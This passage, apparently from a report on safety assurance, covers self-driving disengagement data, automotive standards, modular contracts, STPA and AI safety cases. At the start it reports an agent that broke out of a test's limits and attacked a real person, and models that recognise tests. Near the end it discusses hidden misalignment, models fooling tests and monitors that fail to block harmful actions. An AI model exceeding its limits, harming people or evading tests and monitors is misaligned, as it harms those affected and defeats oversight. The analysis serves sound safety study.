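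Its October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

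The incident did not depend on a broken component. The network connection worked, and the model wrote code and opened accounts competently. Pan and colleagues still class incidents of this kind as reliability failures, because the agents went beyond the limits set for the test. They find failures at several levels, from the agent's discovery of a route to outside systems to weak oversight of the test. Their classification helps show where to add controls. But treating the incident as a shortage of reliability in the everyday sense would be misleading, because a model that pursued the same plan more consistently would have been more dangerous.

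### Counting failures per mile

Stories like these can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks or journeys went well. California has collected better data on self-driving cars. Companies that test there report the miles driven and any "disengagements", when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

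| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clustering (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many but seven times the rate, since its cars drove far less. To estimate the trend, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

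miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where α sets a company's starting rate and β its monthly change. If β is negative, the rate is falling. Cruise's estimate of −0.072 means that its rate fell by about 7% a month, which would more than halve it in a year.

The last column shows whether disengagements came in clusters. If they happened independently, the monthly counts would vary around the model's predictions by a known amount, and φ would be close to 1. Pony AI's φ is almost 3, so the variance was almost three times what it would be if disengagements were independent. Clustered events provide less information, because ten disengagements on one difficult route may all have the same cause. As a rough guide, Pony AI's 43 disengagements provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

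The data don't establish any improvement at Waymo. Its disengagement rate appears to fall slightly if disengagements are treated as independent, but after allowing for clustering, the 95% interval for the monthly change runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%. The falls at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same allowance. Zoox had driven too little for its flat trend to mean much.

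Pan and colleagues say that clustered months, different routes or changes in a company's fleet might explain the extra variation. Failures can also trigger one another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers inserted errors into the parts of a car's software that detect objects and work out the car's position. A model in which an error in one part could cause errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated each part's errors as independent.

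A disengagement rate does not measure safety, even when it is well estimated. A human driver may take over as a precaution, or may fail to take over when the car does something dangerous. By this definition, the crash in Tempe would have counted as a single disengagement, because the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to intervene less, which might make testing more dangerous. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, without an explicit way to weigh their severity.

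Collisions are too rare for Waymo's 2.7 million miles of driving to reveal much about how often they happen. Even if none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would show with 95% confidence only that fatal crashes happen less than once in about 900,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have fatal crashes far less often than that.

For AI agents, the equivalent of miles might be hours of work or the number of times an agent uses a tool. Pan and colleagues know of no public field dataset that records both agents' failures and this kind of exposure. Until one exists, a growing list of agent incidents could mean that agents are getting worse, that people are using them more, or that companies are reporting more.

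### What accident reports leave out

Investigators choose where to stop looking for causes. Leveson illustrates this with an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R, the letter printed for it on the chart. In the flight computer, R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The cause could be the pilot's failure to check the new course, inadequate training, the mismatch between chart and computer, or the lack of an international standard for naming beacons. Leveson says each would fully explain the sequence of events, and choosing only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident.

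This applies to critics of official reports too. An engineer who believes most accidents come from faulty requirements can find a missing requirement in the Warsaw braking logic, while the commission found mistakes by the crew, and both are right about the facts. Leveson also argues that the 1984 poisonous gas leak at Bhopal, India, would have happened eventually even without the maintenance error that triggered it, because years of cost-cutting had weakened the plant's protections. This is plausible, and a similar leak a year earlier did less harm, but nobody can rerun the plant's history to test it.

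Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Ariane engineers had examined seven numbers that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they thought these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Before the explosion, this was one decision among a great many, and the board says that the project's reviews had successfully dealt with thousands of potential failures.

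Those thousands of failures produced no accident reports, which distorts the evidence about reliability. In an invented example, failing parts would cause 1,000 accidents in a fleet of aircraft, but good components and back-ups prevent 990 of them. Another 20 accidents happen with every part working as specified. Investigators write 30 reports, 20 of them about accidents in which no part failed. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that reliable parts do little for safety, because the reports leave out the 990 accidents that were prevented.

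## Standards and modular assurance: dividing the work and adding it up

Engineers prevent many accidents by following safety standards, published documents that set out how to develop and check a system. Each of the main standards for cars covers some causes of harm and leaves the rest to other documents. A car maker that follows them all therefore divides its safety work into parts, and someone has to make sure that the parts together make the car safe.

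### How the standards for cars divide the work

Many industries start from IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, or protection against harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers using it assign each protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests that traffic lights could require level 1, while fly-by-wire flight controls would need level 4. For a function that acts only in an emergency, the probability that it fails when needed must be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

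Car makers have their own version, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and a Fraunhofer institute, explains that the standard includes limits on failure rates for hardware, whereas for software it prescribes methods, such as coding guidelines and tests with deliberately inserted faults. A software team can therefore follow the standard without estimating how often its program fails.

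Engineers who apply ISO 26262 also assume that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. The emergency brake that stopped for a cardboard box with a lorry close behind worked as intended, but it still created a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, where a function is free of faults but not good enough. It lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or in the surroundings as one cause of harm. In this standard, poor robustness is therefore one of several causes of poor safety, rather than a separate property with its own pass mark.

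ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It covers topics such as training data and the properties of AI that affect safety, including robustness and resilience (the ability to degrade gracefully). It also applies to some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The document helps each project build its own argument that its AI is safe enough, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to give detailed requirements for every use.

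The following table applies this division, which is largely ISO's own, to the emergency brake.

| What goes wrong | Main documents |
|---|---|
| A chip fails and the command to brake never arrives | ISO 26262 |
| The camera works, but low sun hides a pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| The model learned from too few pictures of cyclists | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The driver relies on the brake and stops watching the road | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
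| A hacker sends a false command to brake | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The beam of a laser sensor injures someone's eye | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |

ISO describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as complementary. Scholz and colleagues agree, but find that the three main documents remain largely isolated from one another, with little guidance on using them together. They warn of duplicated work and inconsistent practices, and propose a single development process with one model of how hazards arise.

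### A hazard between two documents

Suppose years of grit and wiper use have left fine scratches on a car's windscreen. When the sun is low, the scratches scatter light into the camera behind the glass, and the emergency braking system fails to detect a pedestrian.

The team that applies ISO 26262 looks for faults in electrical and electronic systems. The windscreen isn't such a system, and the camera is working. The team that applies ISO 21448 has tested the camera model in low sun, but with a new windscreen. It treats wear as a fault, and therefore as the other team's job. The model's supplier may also miss the gap, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the people responsible for the whole vehicle.

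A careful reader of ISO 21448 could still catch this hazard, because the standard mentions that a windscreen's optical properties can matter for a camera. The gap comes from how the company divided the work, not from the standard's wording. But dividing teams by document makes such gaps more likely, and both teams can truthfully report that they have finished.

### Laws and principles group the properties differently

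The EU's AI Act also puts risk and robustness in separate articles. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and they may achieve robustness through back-ups or fail-safe plans. The Act has no separate heading for reliability, but it requires systems to "perform consistently".

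Article 9 partly reconnects these requirements. Providers have to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems might interact, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. A provider could find each risk acceptable but not the total, because small risks add up. If a system has 20 hazards, each with a one in a million chance of killing someone in a year, the total chance can be as high as one in 50,000.

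The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One of the standards is EN 18228, which, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), turns the risk management requirements in Article 9 into a structured process.

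Even then, neither article will apply directly to the emergency brake, because cars have their own approval rules. The European Commission's *Article 109* says only that the Act's high-risk requirements must be "taken into account" in new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one that has a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. An emergency brake has a safety function, so it qualifies. A cruise control sold purely for comfort would also qualify if its malfunction could cause a crash. It is less clear whether the definition includes a comfort feature that endangers people only while working as designed, because that depends again on what counts as a failure.

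Voluntary frameworks group robustness differently from EU law, which puts it with cybersecurity. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 discusses robustness under the heading "valid and reliable", which it treats as the basis for the other qualities, and lists "safe" separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a single principle for "robustness, security and safety". These groupings may affect which department in a company has to find out how a brake behaves in low sun, but they don't change the brake's behaviour.

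### A contract for the camera model

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into, so they have to make assumptions about the car. ISO 21448 has a clause on parts developed "out of context" in this way. Engineers can write the assumptions into a contract, which here means a statement that the part guarantees certain behaviour if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. To combine several parts, engineers check that each part's assumptions follow from what the other parts guarantee or from known facts about the car.

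Suppose an emergency brake with three parts has to stop a car travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the highest speed in the US test, before it hits a stationary vehicle.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Daylight and a clean windscreen | Reports a vehicle within 0.3 seconds of its coming within 50 metres |
| Controller | A report from the camera model | Commands full braking within 0.1 seconds |
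| Brakes | A dry road and good tyres | Slow the car by 7 m/s² from 0.2 seconds after the command |

The delays add up to 0.6 seconds, so the stopping distance is

22.2 × 0.6 + 22.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.3 + 35.3 = 48.6 metres.

The car stops with a little over a metre to spare. Engineers can work this out from the three contracts alone, before anyone assembles the parts.

Now suppose that the camera model needs nine pictures in a row before it reports a vehicle. The supplier's test camera took 30 pictures a second, which is where the 0.3 seconds came from, but nobody wrote the picture rate into the contract. In the finished car, the same computer also keeps the car in its lane and has time for only ten pictures a second. Nine pictures then take 0.9 seconds and the total delay is 1.2 seconds. The car travels 26.7 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 23.3, and it hits the stationary vehicle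 at

√(22.2² − 2 × 7 × 23.3) ≈ 13 m/s,

or about 47 km/h. No part has broken down, and every assumption in the table is true.

If the contract had included "at least 30 pictures a second", the conflict would have been visible on paper. The car maker could then have bought a faster computer, or claimed only that the brake stops the car from speeds up to about 69 km/h. The Ariane 5 inquiry made much the same point about the unit whose specification didn't state the limits on its use.

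But nobody can list every assumption. The supplier might think of the frame rate but not of vibration, which can disturb a badly mounted sensor, or of a lens coating that ages in the heat. Experience with earlier products helps, since each surprise can become another assumption listed in the next contract.

### How much an assumption can cost

Contracts can also state probabilities. Let q be the chance that some part breaks its guarantee in an encounter where all the assumptions hold, and let u be the chance that an encounter falls outside the assumptions. Nothing is guaranteed outside them, so the most that engineers can conclude is

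P(brake fails) ≤ q + u.

Suppose q is 0.001, and 1% of encounters happen at dusk or behind a dirty windscreen, so u is 0.01. The upper limit is then 0.011, and ten-elevenths of it comes from u. If the supplier improved its model tenfold, cutting q to 0.0001, the limit would fall only to 0.0101. The car maker would gain much more from a washer that keeps the windscreen clean, or from asking the supplier for a contract that covers dusk.

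### Modules of a safety case

A modular safety case has the same structure as the contracts. Each part gets a module with a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim in the camera model's module might be that the model meets its guarantees, with test results and a description of the training data as evidence. The claim in the top module is that the brake as a whole is acceptably safe, and the argument for it relies on the other modules' claims without repeating their evidence.

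One further module has to contain the argument that the contracts fit together and that the parts don't affect each other in ways the contracts leave out. In the example, this is where someone should have asked what else runs on the computer. No supplier can write this module, because each knows only its own part.

The benefit comes with the first update. If the supplier shows that a new version of the camera model keeps the same guarantees under the same assumptions, the safety-case modules for the controller and the brakes can stay as they are. Scholz and colleagues say that updates to a model must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions, but reassessing them should take less work than writing a new safety case.

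With a learned part, though, the contract may not cover what has changed. Suppose the old camera model ignored steel plates in the road, and the new one mistakes some of them for vehicles. The contract covers only vehicles the model fails to report, so the new version passes, and the car starts to brake unnecessarily on roads under repair. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others, is an extreme case of this problem.

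### The case for dividing the work

A car maker might offer five body types, four camera models and three braking systems, which makes 60 combinations. If each combination took a month to assess fully, assessing them all would take five years. Assessing the 12 parts separately at the same rate would take one year, plus the time to check the contracts. If one camera model changed, the maker would reassess one part instead of 15 combinations.

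Dividing the work also lets specialists do what they are good at. Engineers who understand how brake fluid behaves in the cold seldom understand neural networks too. Suppliers often refuse to share their training data or code, but they can publish a contract without revealing either. After an accident, a contract also helps to show who was responsible. If the camera had delivered 30 pictures a second and the model had still taken 0.9 seconds, the supplier would clearly have broken its guarantee. In the example, however, the supplier didn't state the picture rate and the maker didn't ask about it.

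Aviation provides the best evidence that dividing the work is compatible with very high safety. Designers of safety-critical systems often divide the tolerable risk among subsystems and components and give each a target. The National Academies report a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But pilots, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed a great deal to this record, and aircraft makers analyse the whole aircraft as well as its parts, so the record doesn't show how much modular assurance contributed.

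Modern airliners show how engineers can make a contract hold. Several programs share one computer, and its operating system gives each of them a fixed area of memory and fixed slots of processor time, so a fault or an update in one program can't slow down another. A similar arrangement in the car would have given the camera model a known picture rate, whatever the lane-keeping program was doing. Engineers create this separation by reserving processor time that may sit unused.

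### A simple checker for a complex part

When a part is too complex to assure, engineers can add a simpler one that can override it. For example, a learned program might drive a test car while a short conventional program measures the distance to any obstacle ahead, calculates the stopping distance and brakes if the gap becomes too small. Engineers can test the short program thoroughly or prove that it follows its rule. The safety case for collisions with obstacles ahead then depends mainly on the short program, so developers can retrain the learned one without rewriting most of that safety case.

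In the F-16 fighter, a checker of this kind overrules the pilot, who takes the place of the complex part. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands back control. It doesn't need to determine whether the pilot has fainted or lost track of the horizon. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

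This is easier for an F-16 than for a car because the ground stays where the map shows it, and the map doesn't depend on the pilot's eyesight. Pulling up is also nearly always safe if the system waits until the last moment. Pedestrians move and aren't on any map, and a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

It is also hard to make a checker good enough. The National Academies contrast a leading image classifier, right on 97% of pictures in a standard test, with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common requirement for safety-critical systems. Suppose a system combines such a classifier with a checker, and the two fail independently. To reach one in a billion, the checker may miss at most

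0.000000001 / 0.03 ≈ 0.00000003

of the classifier's errors, or about one in 30 million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 90 million classifier errors without a single miss. A proof that the program follows its rule would help, but it wouldn't cover the sensor that supplies the distances.

This comparison is rough. Naming objects in unrelated photographs is a different task from noticing an obstacle over several seconds, and aviation usually counts failures per hour, not per picture. The 97% figure also appears to allow the classifier five guesses per picture. Still, the classifier's error rate would have to halve 25 times to fall from 3% to one in a billion, which shows why the committee wants the rest of the system to help.

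### When the checker needs the same eyes

The calculation assumed that the classifier and the checker fail independently, but they may not if both need to perceive the same scene. The National Academies discuss a driving system that should work only on motorways, by day and in good weather. A detector has to switch the system off when those conditions don't hold. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a motorway, but the detector may need computer vision to recognise fog, and fog makes computer vision less accurate.

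Fog could then make the camera model and the detector fail on the same pictures, for example by hiding both the horizon and the car ahead. This would be another common-cause failure. A cheap humidity sensor might detect fog less accurately but still be a better checker, because its mistakes would have different causes from the camera model's.

The committee also wants each learned part to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. This is difficult because a model learns only the features it needs for its task. If colour and height distinguish all the vehicles in the training data, the model may not learn to use the number of wheels, and could classify a new three-wheeled vehicle as a small car. Engineers can test the detector on kinds of objects they held back from training. The result is valid only if future novelties resemble those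 objects, which the committee says nobody can check before the system is in use.

Adding radar or laser sensors helps because they can work when a camera does not. But the camera and the radar may share a power supply or a computer, and a program that combines their signals may discard the correct one. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI used as the safety mechanism itself. A learned checker may catch more errors than a simple one, but then engineers have two parts that are hard to assure.

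### Fitting machine learning into contracts

The National Academies study covers what was known at the end of 2024 about physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, not chatbots. The main problem it identifies with modular assurance is that a learned part has training examples in place of the written specification that tells engineers what an ordinary part should do. The examples can never include every combination of camera image and laser measurement, so engineers have to assume that the part will behave sensibly between them.

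This is less of a problem when the right answer is a physical quantity, which is much easier to define than what it means for a picture to contain a pedestrian. Scholz and colleagues describe an electric motor in which a neural network replaces a sensor, estimating the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. Engineers can write a contract for the network almost as they would for the sensor, with a permitted error and a range of conditions, and they can check its estimates against a real sensor's readings. Scholz and colleagues evaluated the network on a 6,000 rpm test motor and say that more powerful applications would need retraining and new validation.

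For parts like the camera model, the National Academies consider scenarios a promising starting point. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. They set a stricter error limit for situations where a mistake would do more harm, and specify how much training data each situation needs and how varied the data must be. A separate team collects the test data. By contrast, ordinary training reduces the average error, which lets a model do badly in rare situations as long as it does well in common ones.

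The committee describes choosing the error limits as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the system. A supplier knows the first two but not the third. For example, the camera model may be allowed more errors if the car also has radar. The limits in the contract therefore depend on the design of the whole car, even if the supplier can later meet them without further contact with the car maker.

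The National Academies also propose a research goal that would make contracts more portable. A learned part would keep the risk below a tolerable level for a range of scenario frequencies, not just one. The supplier could then guarantee that level without knowing exactly where people would drive the car.

The earlier example of a brake in clear weather, rain and glare shows what this might cost. An error in glare caused harm with a probability of 0.2. Suppose the tolerable risk is 20 cases of harm per million encounters. To stay below that in any mix of conditions, including nothing but glare, the model's error rate in glare must be at most

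0.00002 / 0.2 = 0.0001.

If the car maker knows that only 1% of encounters happen in glare, an error rate of about 0.009 in glare is enough. A contract that works everywhere requires an error rate about 90 times lower. The maker could compromise, for example by accepting a guarantee for any region where glare makes up no more than 5% of encounters, but it would have to check that limit before selling the car in a new country.

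A learned part can also output a confidence estimate for the rest of the system to act on. If the camera model can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and the model can try again at closer range. The contract might guarantee that predictions the model gives a 99% probability are right 99% of the time. But engineers establish this with data that should resemble actual use as closely as possible, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption about where the car will be driven.

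Mathematical proof cannot yet remove the need for these assumptions. The committee found that methods for proving a network's robustness worked for simple pixel changes and small networks, orders of magnitude smaller than leading vision models. Many real disturbances, such as a change in the weather, are also hard to express as a set of pixel changes. The committee also found major gaps in the testing of both learned parts and complete systems, and in the understanding of how improving one quality affects the others.

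The committee wants machine-learning researchers to build parts that keep a verified accuracy in all their operating conditions. It also says that such parts will never be perfect and that the system around them has to allow for their mistakes. Building such parts would make contracts easier to rely on, but allowing for their mistakes needs engineers who can see the whole system.

Cars and robots will also keep encountering things that were not in their training data, so developers will have to collect new examples and retrain and reverify the parts for as long as the systems are in use. Reassessing the whole system each time would be expensive, so being able to reassess single parts cheaply would be especially valuable for learned systems. However, their contracts are among the hardest to write.

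## Integrated assurance: starting from the harms of the whole system

Engineers who practise integrated assurance start from the harms that the whole car could cause, and from these they work out what the car needs from its camera model. A supplier can't write a useful contract for the model without knowing those needs.

The best-known method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004. It treats accidents as a control problem, in which controllers, whether people or programs, give commands that don't keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause a bad command, but so can missing information, a flawed specification or two controllers working against each other. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, which may create a hazard even when it operates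 exactly as trained.

### Four steps for an emergency brake

STPA begins with unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the emergency brake, the main loss is death or injury to people in or near the car. One hazard is that the car gets too close to something ahead to stop in time. Another is that it slows so sharply that a vehicle behind can't avoid hitting it. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must not slow so sharply that a vehicle behind can't avoid hitting it".

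The engineers then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The emergency brake's controller sends commands to the brakes. It receives information about what lies ahead from the camera model and about the car's speed from the wheel sensors, but in this car it receives none about the traffic behind. The driver can also brake, steer or accelerate, and a warning light shows the state of the emergency brake. At a higher level, the car maker sends out software updates and receives complaints.

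In the third step, the engineers take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The controller doesn't brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
| It creates a hazard | The controller brakes fully for an empty box with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes only when a collision is unavoidable |
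| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the pedestrian |

The last step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give each unsafe command. The controller might not brake for the pedestrian because the sun has dazzled the camera, which is a robustness problem. A worn connection might stop the command from reaching the brakes, which is a reliability problem. Or a startled driver might press the accelerator by mistake, and the controller might treat this as a deliberate override. In that case no part has failed, and the camera model may have recognised the pedestrian correctly.

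### A requirement that comes from behind the car

The cardboard box example shows how the analysis produces a requirement. The controller brakes fully because it has no information about the lorry. Even with a rear sensor, it would need a way to determine how hard it could safely brake.

Suppose the lorry is following g metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes τ seconds to react and then slows by b metres per second squared. If both vehicles are going fast enough to be still moving when they are closest together, the lorry just avoids the car when the car slows by

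2gb / (2g + bτ²).

With a gap of 10 metres, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a lorry that slows at 5 m/s², the limit is 3.2 m/s², less than half the 7 m/s² the car's brakes can deliver. At 80 km/h, the car would need about 77 metres to stop once the brakes were working, compared with 35 metres under full braking. The longer distance doesn't matter for an empty box, which the car can hit without hurting anyone, but the car could not stop in time for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead.

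The requirement might therefore be that when a vehicle is close behind, the controller must stay below this limit unless hitting the object ahead could injure someone. Testing the camera model alone would not reveal this requirement, because the lorry never appears in its pictures.

The new requirement also changes what the supplier has to measure. Under the old specification, mistaking a pedestrian for a box did no harm because the controller braked fully for both. Now the same mistake could kill the pedestrian. In its robustness tests in rain and glare, the supplier counted how often the model missed an object, and it now also has to count how often the model makes this mistake.

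A thoughtful engineer could have remembered the lorry without STPA. The method's advantage is that it makes engineers consider every command in many different situations, instead of relying on someone to happen to think of the hazard. But they still have to include traffic behind the car among those situations.

### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers have long used two other methods to look for hazards. In a fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. Like STPA, a fault tree starts from harm, so the two differ mainly in which causes engineers look for.

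Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and gave them about two hours of training in each method. The groups then analysed the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, and wrote safety requirements for it. Each group used a different method for each system, so every method was applied to every system.

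| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups found the most requirements and took the longest. They still found slightly more per hour than the FMEA groups, about 23% of the total compared with 21%. The students rated the three methods as similarly easy to understand and use.

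Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the first row recall, which usually means the share of a known set of right answers that someone finds. Here the three figures add up to 100% because the total is everything the groups reported. Nobody had a complete list to check against, so we can't know from the experiment how many hazards all three methods missed. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, because the extra requirements may be trivial. The types of requirement in the second row came partly from a classification in Leveson's own book, which may favour her method. And the groups wrote joint reports, so there are only three results for each method, all from people with little experience. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write down more requirements with STPA, but weak evidence about what professionals would miss.

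Other comparisons used real designs. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body funded by power companies, compared several methods on digital control systems for nuclear plants. By Leveson's account, experts applied each method to the same design, and only the STPA analysts found the scenario behind an earlier event at a plant, which nobody had told them about. Checking an analysis against a real event is a better test than counting requirements, but this was a single event, and the account comes from the method's inventor. EPRI itself concluded more cautiously that no single method was suited to all the hazards of digital control systems.

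The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later had 59 of its staff try STPA in seminars and workshops. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. However, John Thomas, who led the project, had written the STPA handbook with Leveson, and a second team often notices things the first one missed, whatever method it uses. Overall, the evidence suggests that STPA finds hazards that failure-based methods tend to miss, but most of it comes from people who developed or taught the method, and there is much less evidence about what STPA itself overlooks.

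### Applying STPA to AI

The method applies quite easily to AI agents too. A user gives instructions to an agent, the agent sends commands to its tools, a monitor can block some of those commands, and staff can shut the agent down. An analyst might find that the monitor's command to block an email can arrive after the agent has sent it. The monitor could then recognise 99% of harmful emails in a separate test and still stop none of them from being sent.

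*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. It found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. This shows that STPA can be useful for AI, but not how it compares with other methods. A comparison would need separate teams to analyse the same system, as in Stuttgart.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards of whole AI systems and restates each as a constraint that rules it out. One constraint is that safeguards must at all times match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. A developer can therefore break this constraint by installing a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

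### Where robustness and reliability fit in a safety case

Integrated assurance requires both finding hazards and arguing that the finished system controls them. In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed a structure for such arguments in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace each to its evidence. A grounded one follows established safety practice, which includes taking account of the context of use and putting more effort into bigger risks.

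The argument starts with whether using the system is acceptable, given who benefits and who bears the risks. It then moves down to the claim that the whole system is safe in its surroundings, and from there to claims about its AI parts. Habli and several of the same colleagues had earlier developed AMLAS, a method for parts that use machine learning. Engineers using it turn a safety requirement of the whole system into requirements for the model's performance and robustness. They then collect evidence about the training data, the training and the tests.

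The emergency braking system might have to stop the car for pedestrians at any speed up to 80 km/h. The performance requirement could state how many pedestrians the camera model must recognise at 50 metres in ordinary daylight, and the robustness requirement how many it must recognise in rain and glare. Reliability evidence, such as how often the braking command gets through, would support the claim about the whole car. In this structure, a robustness score counts as safety evidence only after someone links it to a hazard.

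Even a detailed safety case can be worthless if its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, which found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI, cites the review.

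### A risk report that relied on limited capabilities

Some AI developers now publish arguments of this kind about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts from a harm to the outside world, a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It supports a low estimate of this risk with eight main claims about what the models can do unnoticed, how likely they are to be misaligned, whether safeguards would stop them and whether the company has considered the right threats.

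One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way these models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Combining four moderate pieces of evidence into a strong one is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before any tests, an aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one passes any given test one time in five. Passing one test lowers the chance to about 5%, and passing a second, independent test lowers it to about 1%. But if a misaligned model that fools the first test always fools the second, perhaps because it can tell when someone is testing it, the chance stays at about 5%. Anthropic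 lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Outsiders could check some of this reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

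The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument better than the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

### How the argument expires

A system can be safe because it can't do much harm, just as a toy car is safe without an emergency brake. But this argument holds only while the system's capabilities are limited, and developers are trying to increase them.

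Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss a serious attempt to act on it. The attempt takes 50 steps, which must all succeed, and the model completes each step with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of a catastrophe is then

0.05 × 0.5 × r⁵⁰.

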